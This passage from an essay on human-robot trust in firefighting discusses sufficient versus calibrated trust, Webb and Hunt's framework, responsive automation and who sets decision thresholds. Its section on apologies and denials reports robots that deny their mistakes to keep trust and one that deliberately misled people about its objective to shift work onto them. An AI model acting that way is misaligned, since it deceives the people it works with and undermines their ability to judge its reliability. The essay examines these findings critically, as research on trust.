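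Aiming for "good enough" trust could still avoid overtrust, as Webb and colleagues hope, if the team stopped raising trust once it had enough. But a team that sets only a minimum has no reason to stop, and a firefighter who is 99 per cent sure of the robot in a steamy room meets any minimum the crew is likely to set.

The obvious fix is to add a maximum, so that the task sets the lowest acceptable trust and the robot's capability sets the highest. In a dry room, any level from 85 to 98 per cent is both sufficient and warranted. In steam, the minimum is still 85 per cent but the maximum is 78, so no level is both. The crew then has to change the job or who does it, and persuading the firefighter to trust the robot more would be a mistake.

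### Apologies, denials and a pendulum

A robot can also gain trust without becoming more reliable. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, let people either send a robot out on its own or steer it by hand while they did a second task. Their statistical model indicated that long explanations were best at repairing trust after a failure, and that denial was best at preventing its loss. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) compared faulty and fault-free robots in two experiments. People's trust in the two differed significantly when the robots were silent but not when they spoke, though the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that speech hid the faults. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a robot deliberately unbalanced a pendulum during a shared task, which misled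 people about its objective and made them do more of the work.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's expressions only partly repaired people's beliefs about its reliability, and its successes and failures mattered more.

A defender of sufficiency can reply that raising trust isn't always deceptive, because trust may have fallen below what the robot deserves. In the firefighting game, the robot refused to help because it was evacuating someone. Players who heard this true explanation afterwards rated the robot's integrity and teamwork higher than they had before the game, while ratings fell among those who heard only that it was busy.

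People can separate evidence of a robot's reliability from charm by asking whether a worse robot would be just as likely to send the same message. If the two kinds of gas-sensing robot apologise equally often, an apology leaves the chance of having the better one at 50 per cent, but three correct reports raise it to 67 per cent. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* recommends giving people something they can examine, such as a photograph of the workspace, and having the robot switch to verification or ask for human confirmation after repeated errors.

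### Webb and Hunt's framework

The 2026 chapter by Webb and Hunt is the most developed proposal for managing sufficient trust. Its subtitle refers to a move from trust repair to trust satisficing, but Webb and Hunt don't ask teams to give up calibration.

Before a mission, the team surveys its members' trust in the robots and then "primes" that trust by explaining how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, to avoid both overtrust and undertrust at the start. Someone who imagines the robot as a loyal search dog, for example, needs to learn that it runs a simple loop of observing and acting. Priming could also mislead, because a flattering briefing might raise trust more than the robot's abilities justify. Webb and Hunt cite work with a chatbot in which information given in advance influenced how trustworthy and effective people found it.

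The team also writes a Concept of Operations, which states who is responsible for what, what the robots may do, when they must report uncertainty and when control passes between robots and people. A slow rover mapping an empty building might have full autonomy, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand control to a person, or the person would have to take it. Crews that first encounter their robots at the scene have little time to write this document, so Webb and Hunt suggest that the emergency services standardise it.

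During the mission, the system repeatedly estimates trust, compares it with what the task requires, and prompts people or robots to act if the two differ. The estimates come from indirect signs, some of which are hard to interpret under time pressure. Webb and Hunt say that shorter decision times can reflect higher trust, but a deadline also shortens decisions. They also note that a person may look at a robot for longer because she feels either secure or uncertain. A system that treated haste as a sign of trust would rate trust as sufficient just when people had stopped thinking about whether to trust the robot.

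The framework offers three responses to a mismatch, and the minimum and maximum suggest when each makes sense. (The rule in this table is not Webb and Hunt's, and the example is the firefighter's robot.)

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is good enough, but trust is too low | Raise trust | Show the crew its record in dry rooms |
| Trust exceeds what the robot can do | Dampen trust | Warn that the sensor is unreliable in steam |
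| The task requires more than the robot can do | Reduce the trust required | Have an operator position the sensor and interpret the readings |

The last two often go together. A warning about steam may keep the firefighter out of the room, but someone still has to find out whether the room contains gas.

Webb and Hunt suggest ranking possible actions by how well they have worked in studies. That would be risky if "worked" meant only that trust went up. Given Mangalindan and colleagues' results, a robot trying to prevent a loss of trust would choose to deny its mistakes.

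The idea of dampening comes from *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020), which pairs it with repair. Dampening reduces overtrust and repair reduces undertrust, so both help calibrate trust. The model also includes "relationship equity", the goodwill that teammates build up over time. A pair with plenty of goodwill can absorb a violation of trust without much damage. This helps a team survive a misunderstanding, but it might also lead someone who has long worked with the robot to dismiss a fault that a newcomer would take seriously. De Visser and colleagues say the model isn't ready for computational implementation.

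After the mission, the team compares its estimates of trust with what people and robots did, corrects the estimates, and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently. The Concept of Operations helps the team tell whether a failure came from a technical fault, a person acting outside their role, or a flaw in the plan. This review is also a form of calibration. In their conclusion, Webb and Hunt present the whole framework as a chance for subtler calibration.

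They call the framework an outline and say the evidence for its trust measures needs strengthening. Parts of it draw on the Bristol experiment with two rovers, but they report no test of the whole framework, so it is unknown whether a crew using it would search a building faster or more safely than a crew with a good briefing and a radio.

### Responsive automation

In a 2021 review, Chiou and Lee doubt that calibrating trust is enough. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes their argument at length. Some experiments have found that calibrated trust didn't lead to better performance, which Chiou and Lee explain in terms of the choices available to the person and the automation, and the consequences of those choices.

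Calibration doesn't matter, for instance, when the person and the automation tend to succeed and fail together. If a firefighter and her robot would both be right in the same 85 rooms out of 100, she will do equally well whichever she believes. Relying on automation can also make sense when the person would do the task better. A firefighter who maps a building more accurately than the robot should perhaps let it draw the map anyway, because that frees her to look for people.

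Chiou and Lee recommend that designers focus on responsivity, which they define as how effectively automation adapts to the person and the situation. The National Academies add directability, the ability of teammates to influence each other's behaviour. Suppose the firefighter doubts a reading taken in steam. If she can have the robot sample again near the floor, away from the leaking steam pipe, she no longer has to choose between accepting a doubtful report and rejecting it.

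Responsiveness adds to the debate because sufficiency and calibration both tend to treat the robot as fixed and the person's trust as the thing to adjust. But it doesn't replace either of them. A robot may promptly do whatever she asks and still have a bad sensor. If it keeps changing how it works, its record also becomes a poorer guide to how reliable its next report will be. The idea is still being tested. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) presented work on whether responsivity can serve as a signal for measuring trust.

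### When to spend the time

A crew can pay for better-founded trust before a mission, during it or afterwards.

| | Measures | Who spends the time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Training, agreed rules, certification | Trainers, testers and crews off duty | Covers only the conditions that people foresaw |
| During | Brief warnings, handovers | The crew, while the fire burns | May come too late |
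| After | Debriefing, review of the logs | The crew and analysts | Helps only on later missions |

Suppose a fire service spends 40 hours testing its robots in steam, and the robots enter 2,000 rooms a year. That is 72 seconds of testing per room in the first year, longer than the firefighter's minute, but nobody has to spend that time next to a room that might explode.

*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) gives six guidelines for planning human-agent teams: anticipate events, allocate tasks adaptively, prepare routines, adapt how members share information and carry out tasks, calibrate trust, and monitor continuously. The guidelines come from published research and two expert workshops. Several of them shift thinking to the time before an emergency. A team can rehearse "plays", patterns of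 coordinated action borrowed from sport, and make work agreements about how much information and autonomy each member will have when things get busy.

Neerincx and colleagues' advice on calibration is less suited to tight deadlines. They recommend "reflective dialogues" in which an artificial teammate prompts people to question automated outputs and consider alternatives. They think these may be especially valuable under time pressure, when people are more likely to accept or reject advice uncritically, but they also want calibration to take little extra effort. A firefighter with a minute to decide has time for one question at most. In training, she could learn to ask a good one, such as "Was that sensor tested in steam?"

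Handovers also take time. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand the scene and 15 to reposition the sensor, control must pass at least 35 seconds before the crew has to decide, so the choice of trigger matters. A system that hands over when the firefighter's trust drops won't help if she overtrusts the robot in steam, because her trust hasn't dropped. Handing over when the robot detects steam would help her, and it requires no estimate of trust, only a test beforehand to establish that steam is a problem.

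Variable autonomy also assumes that the person taking over will do better. Neerincx and colleagues cite a command-and-control study in which adapting the division of work significantly improved efficiency. But an operator whose screen shows only steam may interpret the readings no better than the robot did.

Reviewing events afterwards is the easiest way to correct a rule, if someone recorded what was in the rooms. Without independent gas readings, a log of the robot's reports would show only what the robot reported and what the crew did in response.

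### Who sets the threshold, and who pays for an error?

The threshold C ÷ (C + B) depends on whose harm the commander counts. A commander who counted only harm to the crew would set B at zero and never send anyone in, while one who counted only harm to the people trapped inside would set C at zero and send firefighters in on any report. If the crew learns that someone is in the room, B might rise from 15 to 85, and the threshold would fall from 85 per cent to 50.

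Urgency can thus justify a lower threshold, because waiting does more harm. But Neerincx and colleagues recognise that a deadline may also lower a person's threshold for no good reason. A crew could more easily tell a justified reduction from haste if it agreed in advance on numerical thresholds for an empty room and an occupied one.

People must be responsible for those figures. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that an AI can't bear responsibility, so people should set its goals and constraints and sign off on consequential decisions, with explicit thresholds for deferring to the AI or overriding it. Baber and colleagues take a more collective view, in which the whole team shares the failure and the accountability if a person comes to rely too much on automated teammates and the mission fails.

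This argument has some merit, since the firefighter didn't build, test or buy the robot. But a robot can't lose its job or be injured by gas in any sense that matters to it, and when everyone shares accountability, it can easily happen that no one is held accountable. As a more practical starting point, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025), in *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, propose mapping a system's decision points, where someone or something has a choice of action, and its responsibility points, where it identifies the consequences.

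In the firefighter's case, the depot decides which conditions to test, the fire service decides where crews may use the robot, the commander sets the threshold, and the firefighter decides whether to go in. The firefighter and the person inside bear most of the physical risk, and the person inside has no say in any of these decisions. If the depot tested the robot only in dry air and nobody told the crew, a firefighter who followed the agreed rule and entered a steamy room would be hurt by a mistake other people made weeks earlier.
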